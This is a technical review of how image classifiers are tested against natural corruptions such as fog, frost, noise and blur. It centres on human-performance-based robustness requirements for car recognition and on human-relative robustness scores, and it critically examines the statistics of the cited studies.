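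An engineer who knows how a natural variable is distributed can use a certificate over that variable to calculate an upper limit on the probability of error. Suppose an image is certified for tilts of up to 10 degrees either way, and the camera's tilt follows a bell curve centered on zero. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees, tilt causes an error on that image less than once in 1.7 million times. If it is 5 degrees, the same proof only guarantees an error rate below 4.6 percent. Measuring how much the camera mount tilts may therefore be more useful than finding a stronger proof.

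It also helps to know whether a failure is an isolated point or part of a wide region. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, rendered 3D objects from different camera angles and mapped a network's confidence in the right class. For a teapot, a small change of angle cut InceptionV3's confidence from 100 percent to almost zero, although people in the lab recognised the teapot from every side. Some failures lay inside regions where the network was otherwise very confident, so a test at a few angles could easily miss them. A full map needs Nⁿ images for n variables with N values each, which is practical for two camera angles but not for fog textures. Hamdi and Ghanem instead grow a region outwards from a starting point.

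Research on the safety of vehicles and aircraft deals with likelihood more directly. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. The fog and snow attacks are designed only for the first goal. For the second, *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses a learning algorithm to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

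*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies this approach to a commercial self-driving system. The search adds errors to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, and its reward is higher for more probable errors, which steers it away from bizarre failures. However, the study assumes its error distribution is an upper bound on the perception system instead of fitting it to measured errors, so its ranking of failures depends on that assumption. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) judges a failure generator by how closely its output matches the true distribution of failures, including their full variety.

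Both studies alter what the vehicle's software perceives, not the camera image, so neither ranks failures in fog or snow by likelihood. Work on weather and lighting has so far mapped how perception performs in different conditions instead. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) computes a worst-case probability of error separately for bright and dark conditions, and finds a dependence on light that pooled data would have hidden. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) investigates which combinations of weather and light allow a vehicle detector to meet its accuracy requirement. It notes that the fog density and the rainfall at which a detector first fails are not enough to determine which mixtures of fog and rain it can handle. With such a map and local weather records, an engineer could estimate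 how often a car would meet conditions that its detector cannot handle.

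## Car recognition: requirements set by what people can still see

An engineer who maps the weather in which a vehicle detector is accurate enough needs an accuracy requirement and a range of conditions over which it should hold. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) base both on human performance in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Their rule is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's. They applied the rule to programs that decide whether a photograph contains a car, and set the limits through experiments with about 2,000 people.

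The rule covers far larger changes than a p-norm budget does, because people can recognise cars through heavy frost and strong blur. It also replaces the hand-picked corruption strengths of ImageNet-C with a limit that comes from data.

### From 50 transformations to eight

Hu and colleagues chose which corruptions to test using a checklist of things that can go wrong when a camera system views a scene. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) built this checklist, *CV-HAZOP*, with a risk analysis method called a hazard and operability study. They divided vision into seven locations: light sources, the medium light travels through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. They combined each of the 52 parameters with each of 17 guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less",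 and asked what the combination could mean. For example, "more" applied to the intensity of a light source means the light is stronger than expected, which can overexpose the objects it falls on. The 884 combinations produced 947 entries because some combinations have several meanings.

Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards make programs less accurate. They marked the hazards in pairs of images and ran six programs that estimate depth from such pairs. The programs' error rates were 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as over whole images. The checklist therefore identifies difficult situations, at least for depth estimation, but it doesn't show how often each hazard occurs.

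By 2022 the list had grown to 1,470 entries. Hu and colleagues kept 954, dropping those that concern the algorithm, the number of observers or changes over time, because altering a single image cannot reproduce them. They then collected 50 different image transformations from ImageNet-C and from Albumentations, a software library for altering images. Of these, 45 corresponded to a hazard on the list, and 31 of the 45 could vary continuously in strength. Where several transformations shared a hazard, they kept one. This left eight:

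- shifts in the red, green and blue values ("RGB")
- contrast
- brightness
- colour jitter, which changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue together
- defocus blur
- frost
- JPEG compression
- Gaussian noise

The last step saved money but treated transformations that share a hazard as interchangeable. The project's online *Transformations Collection* lists frost, fog, snow and frosted glass under the same hazard, the texture of the medium. The experiment tested only frost, so it gives no limit for fog. Frost covers parts of a picture with ice crystals, while fog lowers contrast across all of it, and people may tolerate different amounts of each.

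### Measuring visual change

Hu and colleagues set the limit by comparing the altered image with its original, using two existing measures of image quality. They do not use the transformation's own parameter, such as the amount of brightness added, because the same amount can reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash one out in a bright photograph. Many transformations also have several parameters, and the effect of one depends on the values of the others.

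Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered copy. It is 1 when nothing is lost, lower when the change degrades the image, and above 1 when the change improves it. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) estimates whether people can see the change at all, and is infinite when they can't. The visual change between an original x and its altered copy x′ is

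$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}(x,x')=\infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF}(x,x')>1\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A visual change score of 0 means the image has lost nothing people would notice, and a score of 1 means all visual information is gone. In one of the paper's examples, a brightened photograph of a jeep has a visual change of 0.507, and ResNet-50 still labels it a jeep. A blurred copy of the photograph has a visual change of 0.985, and ResNet-50 labels it a salamander. Hu and colleagues report that people have no trouble recognising the car in either copy.

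The jeep is still recognisable at a visual change score of 0.985, which is almost the top of the scale. Visual change therefore doesn't directly measure how well people can recognise an object, and each corruption needs its own limit. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' argument about distances.

VIF also treats every change as a local loss of signal plus added noise. This describes noise, blur and changes of colour or brightness reasonably well, but not a rotated picture or a lorry parked in front of the car.

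VSNR may be less dependable. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) used it alone to estimate how much Gaussian noise people would fail to notice in a street photograph, and got a variance of up to 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in such code, this is a standard deviation of 0.26, the same as level 4 noise in ImageNet-C, which is plainly visible in ordinary photographs. The 2022 definition sets the visual change to 0 when VSNR is infinite, so if VSNR wrongly treated visible noise as invisible, a badly degraded image would count as unchanged.

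### Preserving correctness and preserving predictions

Hu and colleagues state two requirements for each corruption. Let y be the correct class of the original x, and let x′ be a copy altered with randomly drawn parameters. For a classifier f, correctness preservation is

$$P\big(f(x')=y \,\big|\, \Delta_v(x,x')\le t_c\big)\;\ge\;P\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

Accuracy on altered images must be at least as high as accuracy on the originals when the visual change is no more than t_c. This limit is the upper end of the human-tolerated range, the span of visual change over which human performance does not drop significantly in the experiment. Other vision tasks can replace accuracy with other measures, such as the overlap between predicted and true outlines.

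Prediction preservation compares the classifier's answers with its own earlier answers, so nobody has to label the test images:

$$P\big(f(x')=f(x) \,\big|\, \Delta_v(x,x')\le t_p\big)\;\ge\;P\big(f(x')=f(x) \,\big|\, \Delta_v(x,x')\le t_{\min}\big)$$

The right-hand side is the share of answers that the classifier keeps under very slight changes. It can't be the share kept on unaltered images, because that is always 100 percent. For people, Hu and colleagues set t_min so that the mildest 5 percent of changes fall below it. Over the whole range up to t_p, the classifier must keep at least as large a share of its answers as it does under these slight changes.

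Suppose there are only two classes, and a corruption turns a share b of the answers from right to wrong and a share a from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by b − a, but the share of answers that change is a + b. A classifier can therefore preserve correctness while changing many answers, if the gains cancel the losses.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three photographs and two brightened copies of each, one milder than the other. ResNet-50 finds a car in only one of the three originals, so its accuracy is 33 percent. It gives the same answers for the milder copies, but finds a car in one more photograph when given the brighter copies. Hu and colleagues also report 33 percent accuracy on the altered copies, so correctness preservation holds. (If all the pictures show cars, the labels printed with them imply three right answers out of six, or 50 percent, and the requirement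 still holds.) The milder copies serve as the slight changes here, and because the network kept all its answers for them, the required share for prediction preservation is 100 percent. The network kept only five of its six answers across all the copies, or 83 percent, so prediction preservation fails.

The example shows a weakness in each requirement. A classifier that misses two cars out of three passes the first, because it is compared only with its own performance on the original images. It fails the second because one answer changed, even though the change was from wrong to right. As with certificates, a classifier that gives every image the same answer would pass both, so an engineer also needs to set a minimum accuracy on unaltered images. The requirements also limit only the size of the change and, unlike some of the driving rules discussed later, include no preconditions about what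 the scene contains.

### Car or not car in a fifth of a second

To find the limits, Hu and colleagues adapted a design that Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) used in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose "car" or "not car". A noise pattern appeared between images to limit further processing in the brain. The short exposure is meant to make the comparison fair to networks.

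For each of the eight corruptions, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, covering the full range of visual change. Five people labelled each image, giving 40,000 labels for altered images and as many for originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, since anyone who had seen the clear version might remember the answer. Participants also had to pass a qualification test and hidden attention checks. A second experiment repeated the procedure with the small images of CIFAR-10 and four of the corruptions.

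To set the requirements, Hu and colleagues had to change the earlier design of Geirhos and colleagues in two ways. They sampled the whole range of visual change, which the earlier study had not done, because locating a threshold requires it. They also collected quick answers for the original images, because the official labels come from people who could look for as long as they liked. If they had compared quick answers on frosted images with those labels, the effect of haste would have looked like an effect of the frost.

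They estimate that each corruption requires 1,000 seconds of human time, but this includes only the 0.2 seconds for which each altered image is visible. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier experiment of this kind, each trial lasted 2.2 seconds, including 1.5 seconds to answer. At that rate, 5,000 labels take about three hours, which is still far less time than it takes to label a training set.

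Drivers usually have longer to look at a car ahead than the exposure time of a fifth of a second, and with more time they might recognise it through thicker frost. The measured limits therefore describe what people can see at a glance, and may be too lenient for a system that replaces an attentive driver.

### Finding the point where people start to fail

Hu and colleagues estimate each threshold in four steps:

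1. Sort the image pairs by visual change into intervals of equal width between 0 and 1.
2. Smooth the results with a fitted curve to reduce the effect of chance and outliers.
3. In each interval, use a one-sided binomial test to check whether human accuracy is lower than on the originals.
4. Take the first interval with a significant drop, and use its upper end as t_c.

They find t_p the same way, using the share of answers that match those for the original image. The printed procedure differs slightly from this description. It selects the first interval where a probability is at least 0.05, whereas a significant drop would normally require a p-value below 0.05. Using the upper end also includes the interval where people first did worse in the range they supposedly tolerate.

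The table gives the resulting limits on visual change. For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86, but its table gives 0.87 for both. This report uses the values from the paper's table.

| Corruption | ImageNet: correctness | ImageNet: prediction | CIFAR-10: correctness | CIFAR-10: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
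| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

For frost on ImageNet photographs, a model must not lose accuracy at visual changes up to 0.84, and up to 0.91 it must keep its answers as consistently as it does under slight frost. The limit for colour jitter is about half the limit for blur, so visual change does not measure difficulty for people equally well across corruptions.

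For frost, people's accuracy drops at 0.84, but the consistency of their answers drops only at 0.91. This seems contradictory, because accuracy in a two-class task can't fall unless answers change. The difference is probably due to the baselines. The test compares accuracy with accuracy on the original images, but consistency with consistency under the mildest changes. Because different people labelled the original and altered images, some of their answers disagree however slight the change is, and any further loss of consistency must be large enough to distinguish from this disagreement.

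The prediction limit for contrast is harder to explain. It is 0.28 on ImageNet and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 images are much smaller and blurrier. The difference could be due to chance. If the procedure ran independent tests on 20 intervals at the 5 percent level, for example, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 percent, although smoothing the data should reduce this.

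### ResNet-50 in tolerable noise

To check a model, Hu and colleagues draw 200 batches of 50 photographs, alter each photograph at random within the range that humans tolerate, and compare accuracy before and after. They call the difference the reliability distance. A positive value means the model does worse on altered images than the requirement allows.

In Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars was 99.53 percent on the originals and 99.08 percent on the noisy copies. The gap is 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. For a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound, they add 1.645 standard deviations:

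$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 \approx 0.0145$$

The model passes only if this bound is zero or less, so the test does not show that ResNet-50 meets the requirement. For prediction preservation, the gap is 0.0011 with a standard deviation of 0.0045, and the bound is 0.0085. The calculation does not fully support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the network satisfies neither requirement. Subtracting 1.645 standard deviations from the accuracy gap gives −0.0055, so the same method does not show that the network violates the accuracy requirement.

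None of the 13 published models they tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. They find this unsurprising, since nobody had trained the models on data covering the human-tolerated range. Several ImageNet models had a negative gap for prediction preservation, which they take as a sign that the requirements can be met.

The failures may also be due to how the test measures uncertainty. As the paper describes it, the standard deviation reflects how much results vary between batches of 50 images. At a standard deviation of 0.0061, a model would have to be a full percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on the originals to pass. ResNet-50 is already right on 99.53 percent of originals, so even a perfect score on the noisy images would be an improvement of only 0.47 points, which is not enough unless the variation also shrinks. The average over 200 batches is much more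 certain than the result from any one batch. If the batches are independent, its standard error is about 0.0004, and the gap is roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. By that calculation, ResNet-50 does violate the requirement, but only slightly.

The size of the gap is therefore more informative than the verdict. Within the range that people tolerate, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points on ImageNet and by 0.8 to 8.0 points on CIFAR-10. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks, the last two of which come from Kireev and colleagues.

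| Training | Accuracy on originals (contrast test) | Accuracy after contrast changes | Loss from contrast changes | Loss from JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 98.1% | 1.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 6.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Adversarial changes to internal layers | 99.4% | 91.3% | 8.0 points | 4.8 points |

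Training on noise or adversarial perturbations thus harms recognition even at reduced contrast levels where people still recognise cars about as well as before the contrast was reduced, so a safety engineer could not excuse the harm by arguing that nobody could have seen the car. Training on noise helped with compression, so which of these networks is best depends on which corruption the camera will produce.

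Hu and colleagues also argue that their method reveals weaknesses that standard benchmarks miss. The network with adversarial changes to internal layers ranks first of seven on the JPEG images of CIFAR-10-C, but fifth when ranked by how much accuracy it loses within the range of distortion that people tolerate. This is reasonable evidence that the choice of distortion strengths affects rankings. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) later examined how much of the human range ImageNet-C covers, in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*.

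The evidence that prediction preservation finds additional weaknesses is less convincing. A large ResNeXt-101, for example, ranks first of six networks for correctness in Gaussian noise but fifth for prediction preservation. It kept 99.7 percent of its answers, more than any of the other five, yet Hu and colleagues conclude that its answers are inconsistent. It ranks fifth because it kept 99.8 percent under slight noise, which gave it the highest target.

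The other example depends on the JPEG results for CIFAR-10, which appear to contain an error. The network with adversarial changes to internal layers lost 4.8 points of accuracy, so it can have kept at most 95.2 percent of its answers unchanged. The paper reports 97.7 percent over the same range of visual change. The ranking of the seven networks for prediction preservation under JPEG compression is therefore unreliable.

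### A lenient test for people and a strict one for models

The human experiment and the model check treat uncertainty in opposite ways. A change counts as tolerable if the experiment detects no drop in human performance, but a model fails if the check can't rule out a drop in its performance. The experiment could miss a real drop, especially with a small sample.

Suppose an interval contains 250 human labels, and people are right 97 percent of the time on the original images. A binomial test at the 5 percent level would detect a drop in accuracy only if at least 13 of the 250 answers were wrong. If accuracy had fallen to 95 percent, this would happen only about half the time. Forced choice makes the problem worse because participants had no "cannot tell" option, and half of the images contained a car, so a guess was right half the time. If frost hid the car completely in 4 percent of the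 images, accuracy would fall by only about 2 points, and the experiment would miss the drop about half the time. The model, however, would fail if its accuracy fell by half a point.

A range that is too wide requires models to label some images that people could not. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that human performance may seem too hard for models to match. They keep the standard to make the comparison fair, and suggest that models could meet it if trained on corruptions across the whole range, which they leave for future work. Such training might improve the models, but it would not show whether the limits are accurate. A more balanced procedure would set the largest acceptable drop in advance, say one percentage point, and require both the human data and the model data to rule out a larger one.

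Both requirements are also averages over all changes up to the limit. ResNet-50's loss of 0.45 points in noise could be spread evenly, or it could come from a loss of 4.5 points on the noisiest tenth of the images and none on the rest. The second case would be more worrying for a car driving at night, when cameras produce more noise. Hu and colleagues assumed in averaging that all parameter values are equally likely, but they note that this may not suit every application, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. Reporting accuracy separately for each interval of visual change, as they did for people, would show any drop near the limit.

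The task is easy compared with what a vehicle has to do. A model that mistakes a limousine for a minivan still gets "car" right, which is one reason ResNet-50 scores above 99 percent here but much lower when it has to choose among all of ImageNet's classes. People, too, can probably recognize a car at levels of blur where they could no longer name its type. Hu and colleagues used two classes to stay within their labelling budget. Applying the limits in the table to traffic signs or pedestrians would require a new experiment.

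The limits also don't transfer between sets of images. For JPEG compression, the limit is 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on CIFAR-10, where the images have far less detail to lose. Hu and colleagues state that the human data are specific to a task, a kind of image and a corruption. They expect the limits to hold for new images of the same kind, such as road scenes from the same region taken with similar cameras. To support this, they re-estimated the human performance curves from two random subsets, each with 60 percent of the images, and both agreed with the curve for the full set. This is a weak test, because the full set contains both subsets and the subsets share many images. A better test would use new photographs from a different camera of the same type.

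Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023) extended the method to harder tasks. Their framework, *DecompoVision*, splits object detection into finding an object and naming it, with a separate requirement for each part. They proved that a model that meets both requirements also meets the requirement for detection as a whole, though a model can meet the overall requirement without meeting both parts. They also replaced the pass-or-fail verdict with a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model satisfies each requirement. Two detectors had the same average precision for people, 0.39, but one scored 0.77 for finding them and 0.84 for naming them, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The human data for these tasks cover only two corruptions, frost and brightness.

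## Comparing networks with 7,718 people across the whole range of distortion

The car study's requirements average over all changes up to a limit, which can hide a sudden failure just below it, and they don't cover larger changes. Shen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Hu's, instead plot accuracy against visual change from 0 to 1 for people and for networks, and compare the curves.

They also based the visual change score on VIF alone, dropping VSNR, the measure that may treat visible noise as invisible.

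### Robustness as an area

Let a(v) be the probability that a classifier f gives the correct class y for an altered image x′ whose visual change is exactly v. Robustness is the average of a(v) when every value of v from 0 to 1 counts equally, which is the area under the curve:

$$R_a = \int_0^1 a(v)\,dv, \qquad a(v) = P\big(f(x')=y \,\big|\, \Delta_v(x,x')=v\big)$$

A classifier that is always right scores 1, and one that guesses among 16 classes scores about 0.06. A second score, R_p, measures consistency by replacing the correct class y with f(x), the classifier's answer for the original image.

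Shen and colleagues estimate the area for each corruption in five steps:

1. Draw a photograph and a corruption strength at random, with all parameter values in the allowed range equally likely, and alter the photograph.
2. Compute the visual change, and sort the image into one of 40 intervals of equal width.
3. After 50,000 images, calculate the share of correct answers in each interval that contains enough images.
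4. Fit a smooth curve that can only fall as visual change rises, starting from the accuracy on unaltered images.
5. Calculate the area under this curve.

Sorting the images into intervals of visual change before averaging prevents the most common distortion strengths from dominating. If 90 percent of the images had a visual change between 0.6 and 0.9, a plain average would mostly measure accuracy in that range. With sorting, intervals that contain more images have more precise estimates but don't get more weight.

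The smoothing step bridges intervals with too few images. It also relies on the assumption that more visual change never improves accuracy, so the fitted curve would flatten any rise that did occur.

### Two scores relative to people

The corruption error used with ImageNet-C divides a model's errors by AlexNet's. Dividing by human errors instead would show whether a model is better or worse than people overall, but not whether it trails them on mild distortions and beats them on severe ones. Shen and colleagues therefore use two scores. Let h(v) and m(v) be the fitted curves for people and for the model, with areas A_h and A_m. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) are

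$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1-\frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\,h(v)-m(v)\big)\,dv}{A_h}, \qquad \mathrm{MRSI} = \frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\,m(v)-h(v)\big)\,dv}{A_m}$$

HMRI is 1 if the model does at least as well as people at every strength. MRSI is 0 if the model never does better than people. Two invented curves with one step each show how the scores work:

| Visual change | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of the model |
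|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The area for people is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80, and the model's is 0.68. People lead by 0.2 over the first four fifths of the scale, an area of 0.16, so HMRI is 1 − 0.16/0.80 = 0.80. The model leads by 0.2 over the last fifth, an area of 0.04, so MRSI is 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06. Dividing the model's area by the human area would give 0.85, because the model's lead on badly damaged images would offset part of its deficit on the others.

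### Seventy thousand answers

The human experiment followed the design of the car study and showed each image for 200 milliseconds, but participants chose among 16 everyday classes, such as dog, chair and truck. A random guess is right one time in 16, instead of one in two for "car" or "not car", so lost recognition is easier to detect. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16.

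The 7,718 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave about 70,000 answers on altered images and 50,000 on originals. Of the 14 corruptions, nine came from ImageNet-C, four from the Albumentations library and one, uniform noise, from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. The paper counts 21 models, but its table names only 19. They range from AlexNet to DINOv2 and include four adversarially trained networks.

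The 70,000 answers amount to 5,000 per corruption, or an average of 125 in each of the 40 intervals. If people's true accuracy in an interval is 80 percent, an estimate from 125 independent answers has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. Smoothing reduces this error by combining neighbouring intervals, but small differences between a model and people remain uncertain.

Geirhos and colleagues instead tested five or six observers in a laboratory for most experiments. They avoided Mechanical Turk because it offers too little control over viewing times, screens and attention. Shen and colleagues argue that a large number of participants gives a better estimate of average human performance. A large sample reduces the influence of unusual individuals, but it can't correct for poor screens or wandering attention if these lower accuracy across the whole group.

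### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

To compare their test images with ImageNet-C, Shen and colleagues counted an interval of visual change as covered if it contained at least 20 images. The table gives the share of intervals covered. (The published percentages fit 39 intervals, not the stated 40.)

| Corruption | ImageNet-C | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
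| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C has five times as many images per corruption as the new sets, but it still has gaps because it uses five fixed settings. For defocus blur, for instance, it has no images with a visual change below 0.2 or above 0.8. Hu and colleagues had already found that ImageNet-C goes beyond the range humans tolerate for brightness but stops short of its limit for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost.

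The new sets also have gaps at the mild end of shot and impulse noise, because the strength of this noise grows exponentially with the parameter and evenly drawn parameter values rarely produce mild noise. The curves there depend on the accuracy for unaltered images and on the smoothing. Shen and colleagues expect the effect on the area to be small.

Leaving some strengths of distortion out of a test can change which model looks more robust. Almost all of ImageNet-C's images with Gaussian noise have a visual change above 0.5. On these images, a network called SIN is more accurate than a related one, SIN_IN_IN, but SIN_IN_IN has the larger area over the whole range. SIN learned only from images whose textures a program had replaced with those of paintings, while SIN_IN_IN also learned from ordinary photographs. Training on photographs probably helps most with mild noise, which ImageNet-C leaves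 out. Two versions of another network, NoisyMix and NoisyMix_new, score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but NoisyMix_new has the larger area over the whole range.

Measuring consistency instead of accuracy changes the ranking again. Under Gaussian noise, the vision transformer DeiT-B has a larger area for accuracy than ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem, an adversarially trained convolutional network, but a smaller area for consistency, meaning that it changes its answers more often.

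### Where networks fall short of people

In Gaussian noise, no model reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, so every model did worse than people over at least part of the range. DINOv2, DeiT-B and ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem came closest, and all three did better than people above a visual change of about 0.85, where human accuracy falls quickly. They were also the only models to reach an HMRI of 1 for consistency.

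Networks have a built-in advantage on consistency. A network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its curve starts at 1. The human curve starts lower because, as in the car study, different people labelled the original and the altered copy. This difference probably explains why every network was more consistent than people under slight noise, but it doesn't affect the accuracy result. A fairer comparison of consistency would measure how far it falls from its level under very slight changes, as the car study does.

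Two sizes of the same transformer show why one score is not enough. Under uniform noise, the larger DeiT-B has a higher HMRI, but the smaller DeiT-S has a higher MRSI. DeiT-B is more accurate up to a visual change of about 0.8, after which its accuracy falls far below that of DeiT-S. DeiT-B is therefore the better choice for a camera that rarely produces such strong noise.

The largest gap between networks and people was for blur. Shen and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are the most promising design for reaching human robustness, because the three in the study generally did best. But the models also differed in their training (DINOv2, for example, learned from far more images than ImageNet contains), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. No model in the study is newer than 2023, and later ones match people on a harder benchmark, LAION-C.

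### Retraining on the full range

Shen and colleagues then trained two networks further on about 12,000 images altered at strengths drawn from the full range. Five passes through the images were usually enough to show some improvement. The scores below are for accuracy.

| Network | Corruption | Area before | Area after | HMRI before | HMRI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Glass blur | 0.468 | 0.647 | 0.569 | 0.770 |
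| ResNet-50 | Median blur | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.635 | 0.828 |
| ResNet-50 | Frost | 0.429 | 0.575 | 0.521 | 0.690 |
| SIN | Glass blur | 0.334 | 0.572 | 0.407 | 0.687 |
| SIN | Median blur | 0.522 | 0.650 | 0.624 | 0.774 |
| SIN | Frost | 0.423 | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.625 |

These are large gains for little training. For glass blur, the human area works out to about 0.82 from these figures, so retraining closed roughly half the gap between ResNet-50 and people.

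They are weaker evidence for the paper's explanation, which is that the networks had never seen such a wide range of strengths. The experiment did not compare them with networks trained on the five fixed strengths of ImageNet-C. Networks also tend to improve on any distortion they train on. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate network on each of several distortions, and each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on. Training on one distortion seldom helped with the others and sometimes made them worse. Gains on glass blur and frost therefore don't show that a network will cope better with a corruption it has not seen.

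### Corruptions that people find alike

Human testing is the expensive part of this method, and some of it may be unnecessary. Shen and colleagues compared the human curves for all 14 corruptions and found two groups within which they could detect no difference:

- noise: shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform noise
- blur: Gaussian, defocus, glass and median blur, and the plain "blur" from Albumentations

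The other five corruptions, including motion blur, each had a distinct curve.

Two curves count as alike if their 83 percent confidence intervals overlap. This level comes close to the usual 5 percent test, because the intervals of two independent estimates with equal standard errors stop overlapping when the estimates differ by about 1.94 standard errors of the difference. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. With 125 answers per interval and an accuracy near 80 percent, two unsmoothed estimates would have to differ by almost 10 percentage points before their confidence intervals separated. Smoothing lowers this threshold, but the curves within a group could still differ by a few points.

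If the groupings are valid, one human curve can be used for all four kinds of noise and another for all five blurs, so seven experiments would replace 14. Shen and colleagues estimate that one full experiment takes about 5.55 hours, or 10,000 answers at two seconds each.

They also propose a test that takes about five minutes and finds similar corruptions without the full experiment. Participants look at altered images and say whether the same corruption produced them. If their answers are no better than chance, the corruptions count as similar. The test would miss pairs of corruptions that look different but make objects equally hard to recognise, and its result depends on who takes part.

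Networks need to be tested on each corruption separately, even when one test would be enough for people. Most models came closer to human performance in uniform noise than in Gaussian noise. Below a visual change of 0.8, the models did about equally well in both. Above 0.8, the human curves for the two kinds of noise stayed similar, but the networks did better in uniform noise.

Training can make such differences extreme. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, it did no better than guessing on uniform noise. A network trained on every distortion in the experiment except uniform noise scored only 11 to 14 percent on it, while a network trained on uniform noise scored above 70 percent. At the time, Geirhos and colleagues had only informal evidence that the two kinds of noise are about equally hard for people. Shen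 and colleagues have since measured this, with curves for uniform noise and for impulse noise, which is another name for salt-and-pepper noise.

### Limits of the scale and of the human data

The method covers only changes to pixel values, because VIF can't score a rotated picture. Geirhos and colleagues found that people handle rotation much better than the networks they tested, so a network could have an HMRI of 1 for every type of noise and blur and still fail when the camera is tilted.

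The area also depends on how VIF spaces the images. The invented model from earlier, with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6, has an area of 0.68. A second model with an accuracy of 0.67 at every strength has an area of 0.67 and ranks just below it. If another quality measure kept the images in the same order but squared their scores, the first four fifths of the scale would shrink to 0.64 of its length and the last fifth would grow to 0.36. The first model's area would fall to 0.66 while the second's stayed at 0.67, so the ranking would reverse without any change in the models' answers.

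Shen and colleagues chose VIF because its mathematical definition makes clear which changes it can handle. Newer measures that use neural networks cover more kinds of change, but which ones they handle depends on their training data in ways that are hard to predict. No image measure guarantees that distortions with the same score are equally difficult. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) used two other measures to set five levels for new sensor faults, but level 5 was often harsher for these faults than for natural corruptions.

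Human accuracy can set the severity scale instead. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) converted human accuracy to log-odds and measured how far each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength lowered it, in units of the normal variation on undistorted images. Some distortions that look very different were equally hard for people. Such a scale matches human difficulty by design, but it requires human answers for every condition, while VIF needs only the original and distorted images.

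Their results also raise doubts about giving every degree of distortion equal weight. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did not do significantly better than chance, and Xu and colleagues leave the most extreme group out of their comparisons with models. Shen and colleagues' area includes such images wherever a corruption produces them. Visual changes above 0.85 make up 15 percent of the scale, however rarely a camera produces them. Part of a model's score can therefore come from images that most people would mark "cannot tell" if they had the option. Shen and colleagues note that users can choose other weights, for example to favour heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

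A single average can also hide how models' behavior changes with distortion. When Xu and colleagues compared models' mistakes with people's, they found that convolutional networks made more humanlike mistakes than vision transformers under moderate distortion, but less humanlike ones under strong distortion.

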